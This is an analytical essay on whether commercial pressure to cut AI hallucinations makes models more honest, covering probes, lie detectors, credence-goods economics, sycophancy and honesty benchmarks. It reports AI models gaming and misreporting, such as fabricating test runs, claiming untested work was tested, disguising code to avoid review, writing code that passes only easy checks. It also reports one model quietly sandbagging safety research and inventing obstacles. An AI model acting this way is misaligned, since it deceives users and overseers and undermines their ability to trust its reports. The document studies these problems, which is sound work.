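Reporter A answers from the model's internal information about what happened, while Reporter B answers with its prediction of what a human viewer would conclude. They give the same answers wherever the viewer can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't favour one over the other. If the third case gets into the training data and the viewer labels it "there", training will penalise Reporter A. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about chatbots, arguing that if human graders make no mistakes, training rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for saying what the graders think is true.

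Researchers could stage some thefts with faked footage and label them correctly. That would rule out the simplest version of Reporter B, but not one that imitates a viewer who knows about those particular tricks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A probe trained on labelled sentences is a very simple reporter with the same weakness, because its labels come from facts people can look up. On a sentence like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", a direction that tracks what the model takes to be true would score almost the same as one that tracks what an informed person would accept. The unsupervised method was partly an attempt to avoid this problem by not using human labels.

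### Detecting errors and detecting lies

A product detector should flag statements that are wrong. A detector built for honesty should flag statements that the model doesn't believe. The sales assistant with the phone that isn't waterproof shows where the two differ:

| What the assistant believes | What it says | Error detector should | Lie detector should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not waterproof | "No" | Pass it | Pass it |
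| Waterproof | "Yes" | Flag it | Pass it |
| Not waterproof | "Yes" | Flag it | Flag it |
| Waterproof | "No" | Pass it | Flag it |

A probe trained on correctness learns to label the second row positive and the fourth negative, the opposite of how a lie detector should label them. In ordinary use this may not matter much, because a capable model's beliefs are mostly right, so the statements it disbelieves are mostly false. But the rare cases where the model's belief and the truth differ are the ones that matter for finding out whether it is being honest.

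The two kinds of research still use the same probes and much of the same data, and both need access to activations, which outsiders can't get for closed models. Goodfire trained its probes on questions that Obeso and colleagues had published. Two of those researchers did their work in a training programme for AI alignment researchers, and Orgad and colleagues had an AI alignment grant and a gift from Google. Ideas and money therefore move in both directions between safety research and product detectors.

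Commercial work doesn't supply labels for what a model believes. A company can check whether a citation exists by searching for it, but no search shows whether the model believed it existed. *Did you lie*, a study from July 2026, argues that lie detectors need to be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and finds that most existing test models don't meet this standard. Its researchers trained 13 new models to lie, and the models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed otherwise. When a prompt told models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse when models had been trained to lie.

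That is discouraging, because safety researchers worry most about models that learn to deceive during training. An error detector could still catch such a model if it lied about checkable facts.

Both kinds of detector have trouble with misleading statements that are literally true. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some open models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. A probe for false statements would miss an assistant that misleads a customer by truthfully saying that the phone has survived heavy rain.

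### Whether probes read beliefs

The titles of some of these papers suggest that probes reveal what a model knows or when it lies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) dispute this for both Azaria and Mitchell's probe and the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues. Their first objection is empirical: on Llama 30B, both methods failed to generalise in basic ways, such as from plain statements to their negations. A probe that labels "Paris is in France" as true but mislabels "Paris is not in France" probably isn't detecting a belief about Paris.

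Their second objection would apply even to a probe that passed such tests. In a set of simple facts, many properties correlate with truth, such as being widely believed or appearing in an encyclopedia, and a probe could learn any of these instead. Training the probe without labels doesn't help, because "most people would agree with this" also tends to be true of exactly one statement in a contrasting pair.

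In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the usual arguments against models having beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake, and that the question is largely empirical. A system may need to keep track of the truth to do something else well, and this could apply to predicting text. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, a good sentence to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to call it an old misconception. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the argument that models can't represent the world because their training only rewards predicting the next word.

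Better data answers part of the empirical objection. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to find invented names and dates also detected wrong answers to maths problems. On Llama 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. A probe that had learned only what fake names look like shouldn't be able to do that. But the probes might have learned to detect uncertainty, which accompanies errors in both tasks and isn't the same as disbelief.

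Experiments that change the activations offer a better answer to the second objection. As Prasad and colleagues explain, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about a concept. If altering that part of the activations changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, that is evidence that the model uses the information. The known-name features meet this test. A representation of belief would have to meet it across many tasks, affecting both what the model says about Paris and the directions it gives to someone travelling there.

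A company that wants to catch errors doesn't need to know whether the probe detects disbelief, uncertainty or an obscure topic, as long as its flags are right often enough. But the dispute matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model is lying, because a probe that detects uncertainty would flag an honest guess and miss a confident lie.

### Fabrication that a model seems to know about

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, provides the most direct recent evidence of a model knowingly making something up. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users have access to it.

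Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at a given token into a written description. With this tool, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe. An AI investigator built on Claude used the tool to read conversations and look for places where the model's internal activity differed from what the model wrote. People then reviewed the patterns the investigator found.

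In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two possible strategies. It could not run code, but it wrote in its notes on testing that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic calls this pattern "fabrication awareness".

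If the descriptions are accurate, the model internally represented the statement as false, so the statement was a lie by the working definition of belief used here. A customer would see it as just another hallucination. A detector for invented names and citations might well miss it, because the sentence contains neither, and searching the web wouldn't help. The investigator also found cases where the model seemed to represent a caveat as important but left it out of its answer.

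There are several reasons to interpret this cautiously. The activations came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. Monitoring had already flagged most of the conversations as concerning, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic says it saw similar issues in earlier models and does not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

The descriptions might also be wrong, since another model writes them. In the game example, anyone could confirm that no simulation had taken place, because the model had no tool for running one. This shows that the description was right about what happened, but not that the model was representing those events as it wrote the sentence. Investigators would need these descriptions most when they have no such evidence, which is also when errors in the descriptions would be hardest to detect.

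## Which errors the market pays to remove

A law firm or hospital can complain only about errors it notices. A law firm can catch a fake court case in seconds by searching for it, but it may never find out that advice about whether to settle a lawsuit was bad. If developers work hardest on the errors that lose them customers, they will tend to remove the ones customers can detect and leave the rest. Economists have studied the same problem in markets for car repairs and medical treatment since the 1970s.

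### Paying for quality that buyers can't see

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before buying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer has to drink it to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still can't tell whether it needed the new part.

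Some qualities of an AI assistant are harder for buyers to check than others. A law firm can check whether the product opens its files before signing a contract. After a few months, the firm has a fair idea of how often the product invents court cases, but it may never learn whether the product's advice was good.

Markets can still supply quality that buyers can't see if poor quality costs the seller money, as it does when the seller is liable for harm. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006) shows that, in theory and under certain conditions, experts will treat customers honestly if customers can verify which treatment they received, or if the expert is liable when the treatment doesn't solve the problem. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter 2011) tested this on 936 participants and found that liability made a large difference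 and verification made little. A log of an AI model's searches is roughly equivalent to verifying the treatment, so a buyer might gain more from a vendor that pays for its model's failures than from a log. But no vendor will pay for a loss that the customer never notices or can't trace to the model.

Reputation depends on earlier customers having found the errors. If they couldn't find them, they will have recommended the product for things they could judge, such as how clear its answers were. In the experiment, letting sellers build reputations had little effect.

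Certification relies on an expert's judgement instead of the buyer's. Magesh and colleagues did something similar when they graded legal research tools by hand. An expert can find errors that a busy customer would miss, but expert review is expensive. Vendors can also keep their results private, as at least one did in the Vals test of legal research.

Unlike a dishonest mechanic, who knows the part wasn't needed, a developer often doesn't know whether its model's advice was good, so neglect is more likely than fraud.

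### One legal question at three levels

Suppose a landlord sues a bakery for $60,000 in unpaid rent and offers to settle for $40,000. The bakery's lawyer asks an AI assistant what to do. It recommends fighting the claim because the landlord never repaired the roof, and cites a case in which a court let a tenant withhold rent.

The table shows three ways this advice could be wrong. The figures for harm and the chances are made up, and the last column assumes the vendor pays in full for any harm that someone traces to its product.

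| Question | Time to check | Harm if wrong | Chance someone traces it | Vendor's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the case exist? | Seconds | $5,000 | 90% | $4,500 |
| Does it support the argument? | An hour | $10,000 | 30% | $3,000 |
| Was fighting the right decision? | Perhaps no amount is enough | $20,000 | 1% | $200 |

On these figures, the vendor should spend up to $4,500 to prevent the fake case but only $200 to prevent the bad strategy, which does four times as much harm.

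The last question is hard because knowing the outcome isn't enough to answer it. Ignoring legal fees, fighting was the better choice if the bakery had more than a one-in-three chance of winning, and a loss wouldn't show that its chance was lower.

A firm could compare assistants by their results over many cases. If one assistant's advice wins 60% of the time and another's wins 50%, the firm would need about 390 similar cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer with thousands of similar claims could do this, but a bakery with only one claim could not.

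Errors that are easy to check are also easier to fix. An assistant can look up a citation in a database before showing it to a lawyer, and a developer can automatically reward correct citations during training, but there is no database of correct legal strategies. So if fake citations disappear before bad strategic advice does, this could be because customers demanded it or because fake citations were easier to fix.

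### Fake citations and misread ones

Under either explanation, citations of invented cases should have declined faster than citations of real cases that don't support the point. No published study seems to have tracked both errors across several generations of the same product, so the evidence is indirect.

The best evidence comes from HalluHard, a test of cited answers by Fan and colleagues. On research questions, web search removed most of Claude's faulty references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. This compares one model with and without search, not an old product with a new one.

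What vendors promise follows the same pattern. The "hallucination-free" claim from LexisNexis covered only linked citations, which a customer can check by clicking.

Charlotin's database of court decisions can't show how common misreadings of real cases are. Judges and opponents notice a nonexistent case far more easily than a misread one, so the database would contain few misreadings even if they were common.

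### Training on approval

Developers also train models on people's approval, which can make errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people would rate highly.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide within three minutes which answer was right. These participants earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

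In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the programs and usually tried two or three simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Rise in approval of wrong answers | Evaluators' error rate, before | After |
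| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 23.5 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

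Training moved the models' errors to places the students didn't check. The reading model learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it, and to make consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and sometimes passed every test the students tried while failing others.

The models were small and are now old. The evaluators might have done better with more than three minutes, though many customers probably spend less than that checking a chatbot's answer. The reward would favour persuasive wrong answers whether or not the models intended to mislead anyone, so the results don't show that they did.

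Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code (AUROC 0.993). The probe did no better than chance on these models.

### How much flattery users want

A similar problem occurred in a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's conclusion that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

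OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests had not revealed a problem, although some experts had been concerned about the model's style. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company launched the update because of the positive results and withdrew it after three days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

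The episode is some evidence against the view that the market rewards flattery, since OpenAI evidently decided that keeping this version would be worse than the embarrassment of withdrawing it. The evidence is only partial because milder flattery might have gone unnoticed.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored 53% to 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, they differed greatly:

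| Version | Right answers after repeated challenges |
| --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On a five-point scale, people were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the final email.

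The policy questions had no correct answers, so these people weren't choosing falsehoods over facts. The objective version was also told to point out problems in the user's reasoning, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found more encouraging results. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money and forecasting share prices. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no AI, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

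The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, while the sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to do so. Even so, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on questions with right answers by 0.12 standard deviations, and it tended to pull people away from their initial leanings. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

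The two studies are consistent if users like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on questions where a neutral model would agree about half the time. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. A developer might therefore gain nothing by adding flattery but lose users' approval by removing it.

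Other studies suggest that demand for flattery is stronger in personal conversations. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say their chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

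A company buying an AI assistant for its staff may care more about accuracy than the staff do. But if it chooses the product by asking them how satisfied they are, it may also end up with an assistant that flatters them.

### False reports about finished code

Market pressure to remove errors probably works best in programming, where customers can also catch a model's false statements about its own work. If an assistant says that all the tests pass, the programmer can run them, and an assistant that is often wrong about this wastes the time it was supposed to save.

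In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports a large improvement in the honesty of its models' code summaries. Some earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time on its test. Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models tested.

The test works as follows:

1. Anthropic takes a record of coding work from an earlier training run. It contains a clear failure, such as a failing test or a missing feature.
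2. It gives the record to the model being tested, as if that model had done the work.
3. A user's message asks for a summary, sometimes with encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!"
4. The summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failure.

Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user, so the results don't show how often any model misleads users in ordinary use. The records are also shorter than real ones with similar failures, and the tested models were describing work they had not done themselves. Anthropic believes the ranking of models still predicts how they compare in practice. That seems reasonable, but the size of the improvement may be different in ordinary use.

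The test also counts omissions without establishing what the model believed, so a model that overlooked a failing test would get the same score as one that hid it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no sharp line between the two, but argues that ignoring mistakes becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting them.

Mythos 5 also misreported its work in real use. Anthropic reports, for example, that the model claimed to have tested something end to end when it hadn't, and that it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

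Some of the remaining problems are harder for a customer to catch. In one test, a script treated two missing ages in a set of 42 records as zero, which distorted the average. Opus 4.8 fixed the script and told the user. Mythos 5 mentioned that the zeros skewed the results, but called the error a "convention" and kept it. Nothing it said was false, but a hurried reader could easily miss that the script was wrong.

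Mythos 5 also did worse than Opus 4.8 when asked to do things that required tools it didn't have, such as running code. It avoided inventing a result in 87% of 500 such requests, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. A user who doesn't know that the tool is missing is less likely to catch an invented result than a programmer who can rerun a failing test.

These results fit the idea that customers get the honesty they can check, but they don't show that customers caused the improvement. Anthropic had safety reasons to reduce such failures, which it treats as possible alignment problems. A failing test is also easy to detect automatically, which makes honest reporting about it easier to train.

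### Voting information

Even an easily checked error can persist if it doesn't hurt anyone with influence over the developer. Anyone can look up a voter registration deadline on an official website in about a minute, yet chatbots often got such facts wrong before the US midterm elections in November 2026.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers asked the services common questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 closely contested races. In a sample of October's answers on how to vote, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for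 ChatGPT.

Claude did worst on this test, even though Anthropic reported a large improvement in its honesty about code. Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit says it got comparable results on the website.

Incentives may explain some of the contrast. A programmer who finds a false report can switch to another assistant the same day. A voter who misses a deadline that a chatbot got wrong loses a vote, may never trace the loss to the chatbot, and is often not a paying customer. Unlike the lawyers who filed fake citations, the voter also has no opponent or judge looking for the mistake.

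People who ask in Spanish may have even less influence. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. Getting no answer is safer than getting a wrong deadline, but the voter still lacks the information.

Public tests can supply some of the missing pressure. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding voting information to ChatGPT from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. OpenAI may have done this to protect its reputation, out of concern for elections, or both.

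Such efforts did not remove the errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which six chatbots made more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots had often relied on websites with incorrect information, some of it apparently written with AI.

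## Whether fewer hallucinations make a model more honest

Customers who pay for accuracy might also get a more honest model, even if they can't check whether it is honest. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it doesn't know might also be less willing to tell a customer that a phone is waterproof when it knows the phone isn't. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. So far, training against hallucination seems to make models more candid about gaps in their knowledge, but there is little sign that it stops them from saying things they believe to be false.

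### The case that honesty carries over

To abstain well, a model has to detect whether it has the answer and respond accordingly, even when a guess would sound better. Honesty about other things seems to require much the same ability. Kadavath and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who tested whether models could predict which of their own answers were right, treated calibration and self-knowledge as parts of honesty. They hoped their results would help others train more honest models.

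*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an honest model as one that answers when it knows and declines when it doesn't, so abstention training counts as honesty training almost by definition. But the paper tests models on ordinary factual questions, where they have nothing to gain by lying.

There is better evidence that narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a security class. The model therefore seems to generalise the kind of character that the examples imply. Training a model to admit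 ignorance might make it more like a candid expert, or more like a student who has worked out how to score well on exams.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues more formally that rewarding accuracy can produce honesty. It concerns the Scientist AI, a design championed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which would make predictions without goals of its own. Training would reward accurate predictions and ignore their consequences, so the system would gain nothing by misleading people. The paper also argues that deceptive predictors would be exponentially rare. One objection it considers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report information it holds internally.

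Even if this argument works for the Scientist AI, commercial assistants don't meet its main condition. Developers reward them for finishing tasks and pleasing users, so an answer's effect on the reader does influence the reward.

Even if reducing hallucinations doesn't make a model more honest, the tools developed for it may help with honesty research. Safety researchers can use the probes and confidence scores that companies built to catch errors, though a probe trained on errors may not detect lies.

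### The case that models learn to predict the grader

Training can reward only what a grader marks as correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 training questions, but the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. An answer marked right earns 1 point, and one marked wrong loses 1.

| What the model does | Marked right | Marked wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says what it believes | 980 | 20 | 960 |
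| Says what the key will accept | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The reward never favours the model that says what it believes. Both models would score 1,000 with a perfect answer key, and any consistent mistake in the key would give the other model a higher score.

Abstaining doesn't necessarily show that a model is honest, either. One model might say "I don't know" because it has no belief about the answer, and another because it expects the grader to mark its answer wrong. Both would decline to guess an obscure birthday. But if the answer key repeats a popular misconception, the second model would confidently state it.

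Whether fewer hallucinations make a model more honest is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Commercial training for factual accuracy consists almost entirely of cases where the grader can tell what is true, and those cases can't distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it predicts the grader will accept.

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, as developers sometimes do. For example, larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Even larger models later did better, which a developer could call an improvement in honesty, even though greater knowledge would explain it.

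Those who think that training a model to hallucinate less also makes it more honest could argue that, if the grader is nearly always right, saying what it believes is easier for the model to learn than predicting the grader. To predict the grader, the model would need to know both the facts and where the grader is likely to be mistaken. This argument is plausible for trivia, but less plausible where graders have regular weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit, as when models learned to write programs that passed only the easy tests.

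### How MASK measures lying

Ordinary factual questions can't settle this, because the honest answer is usually also the one that scores best. MASK, the test by Ren and colleagues, creates situations in which a model has a reason to say something it doesn't believe. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test works as follows:

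1. The model receives a prompt that pushes it to state something false. For example, it might have to write a charity's funding appeal that would read better with a higher poverty rate.
2. The researchers separately ask for the same fact in neutral terms, several times, to establish what the model believes.
3. Another model converts each response into a definite answer, such as "11.4%". Vague statements like "some people say" count as no answer.
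4. A program compares the answers. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses the benchmark and summarises its six kinds of pressure. Some prompts push the model to deny a well-known fact, or one given to it privately in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, write disinformation, or stand by a falsehood it has already told.

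In the original results, from early 2025, leading models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but to score lower on honesty. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when they are reversed, was 0.87 between computing power and accuracy and −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

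The negative correlation probably makes large models look worse than they are. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model also gains when it evades the question or has no stable belief to contradict. Larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, which gave them more chances to lie. The two models below are invented:

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
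| Examples with a stable belief | 50% | 90% |
| Share of those beliefs it contradicts | 50% | 40% |
| Lies, as a share of all examples | 25% | 36% |
| Honesty score | 75% | 64% |

The large model is more likely to say what it believes, yet it gets the lower score. So the MASK results don't show that scale makes models less honest. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy makes models honest, because the most accurate models still lied often. None of the leading models was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples, and the rest of their responses were lies, evasions or cases where the model had no clear belief.

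MASK's scoring seems fairly reliable. People who labelled 150 examples agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, after removing the pressure on it, for instance by taking it out of the role it had been playing. Its answers matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that many of the lies weren't just confusion. However, MASK covers only false statements, so a model that misleads people by leaving something out can still get a perfect score.

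Ren and colleagues also raised honesty without teaching the models any facts. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. Training the models' internal activity to resemble the activity an honesty prompt produces raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. So at least some of the lying came from how the models responded to the situation, which more knowledge would not change.

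In another experiment, the researchers asked models to choose between outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued them. The outcomes included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest acts more tended to lie less on MASK (a correlation of about −0.5 over all examples). The same honesty training could have produced both the preferences and the lower rate of lying, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. It does suggest examining what training teaches a model to prefer. Rewarding correct trivia answers may hardly affect those preferences.

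### Whether the measures move together in newer models

Anthropic measures several of these properties separately in its system cards, the reports it publishes on testing its models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on the MASK benchmark and on separate tests for factual errors, questions with false premises, and invented inputs, such as describing the contents of a file the model never received.

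That model improved in both factual accuracy and conduct. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that it also got 70.8% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, the test of answering from memory, which was the highest score among the models compared. In a test of facts across 12 languages, it answered only 12.1% of the questions wrong and said it was unsure on 55.2%. These results are some evidence for transfer, but developers change many parts of training between models, and work aimed at honesty could have improved its conduct while other work improved its accuracy.

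The measures diverged for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. Anthropic used the public part of AA-Omniscience, so these scores differ from those on the leaderboard.

| Model | Honesty rate on MASK | Right minus wrong answers, per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | Below 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91% | Slightly above 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 57 |

Opus 5 had the lowest factual score and the highest honesty rate. That ordering could be a coincidence, since there were only three models. The fall from 91% to 85% is probably real, because the test had 904 prompts, which puts the margin of error on each rate at about two percentage points.

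Mythos 5.1 also abstained less than Mythos 5, on only about 2% of the factual questions. It got about 77.5% right and 20.5% wrong, based on the 57-point gap between its right and wrong answers. The details suggest that the drop in abstentions and the drop in honesty under pressure had different causes, although their occurring together fits the theory of transfer. Anthropic traced the lower honesty rate to Mythos 5.1's greater tendency to follow system prompts that steered it towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's written reasoning identified the claim as false and the request as low-harm, and the model then complied.

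The model already had the facts, so neither better knowledge nor a better sense of when it was unsure would have helped. Some of these responses may be fairly innocent, since Anthropic's rules exempt persuasive writing on request. A person who asks for a speech by a moon-landing sceptic isn't deceived by it. The exemption is harder to apply when a business writes the instructions and a customer reads the result. Anthropic itself calls the change a regression.

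Mythos 5.1 improved on other measures. Anthropic's automated audit used other AI models to put it through about 4,100 test scenarios. It invented inputs much less than earlier models did, and it was also less sycophantic and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Customers can often catch an invented file or an unfinished task, so these results are roughly what one would expect if customers pay for honesty they can check.

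Commercial demand may even work against the kind of honesty that MASK measures. The company paying for a model usually supplies the system prompt, and some companies want an assistant that follows instructions exactly. The phone manufacturer that told its assistant to close the sale would complain if the assistant invented a warranty that the company then had to honour, but not if the assistant oversold the phone and nobody noticed.

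Even the factual measures don't always agree. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and net score, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. Good calibration about facts doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2, the next version, was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" when it helped teams of experts with research. It overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

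All these honesty tests are also weakened because models increasingly recognise them as tests. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during audits, it found that recognising a test had affected a choice the model made in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how this changed the models' behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more honest than usual, which would inflate its score, or it might conclude that nobody will be deceived and write the false claim, which would lower its score.

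### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers the user and then, on request, writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a coding task can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and gain more by admitting it.

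OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, cheating on tests and ignoring instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. If it misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its misbehaviour (4.4/20).

The confession results are moderately good news for honesty, but they aren't evidence that accuracy training produces it. The model confessed because OpenAI asked it to and rewarded it for doing so. It often confessed even before this training, which made it only modestly more honest. The results suggest that honesty training can carry over to new situations, since the tests differed from the training tasks.

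Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, either. The phone assistant could still tell a customer that the phone is waterproof and then admit to the manufacturer that this was false. The manufacturer might not mind, because it asked for the sale. OpenAI also found that when models failed to confess, it was often because they didn't realise they had done something wrong.

The method also depends on a grader, so in principle it has the same problem as rewards for accuracy. If a model knows about a fault that the grader can't see, a report that omits the fault could earn full marks. OpenAI argues that admitting a fault is usually easier than inventing a convincing cover story, so training should arrive at the honest report first. That seems reasonable for crude cheating, but more doubtful for a capable model whose fault would be hard for anyone else to find.

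### Quietly doing worse work

A more recent OpenAI study found dishonesty in a model that hallucinated much less than its predecessor. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the problem, the company gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability research.

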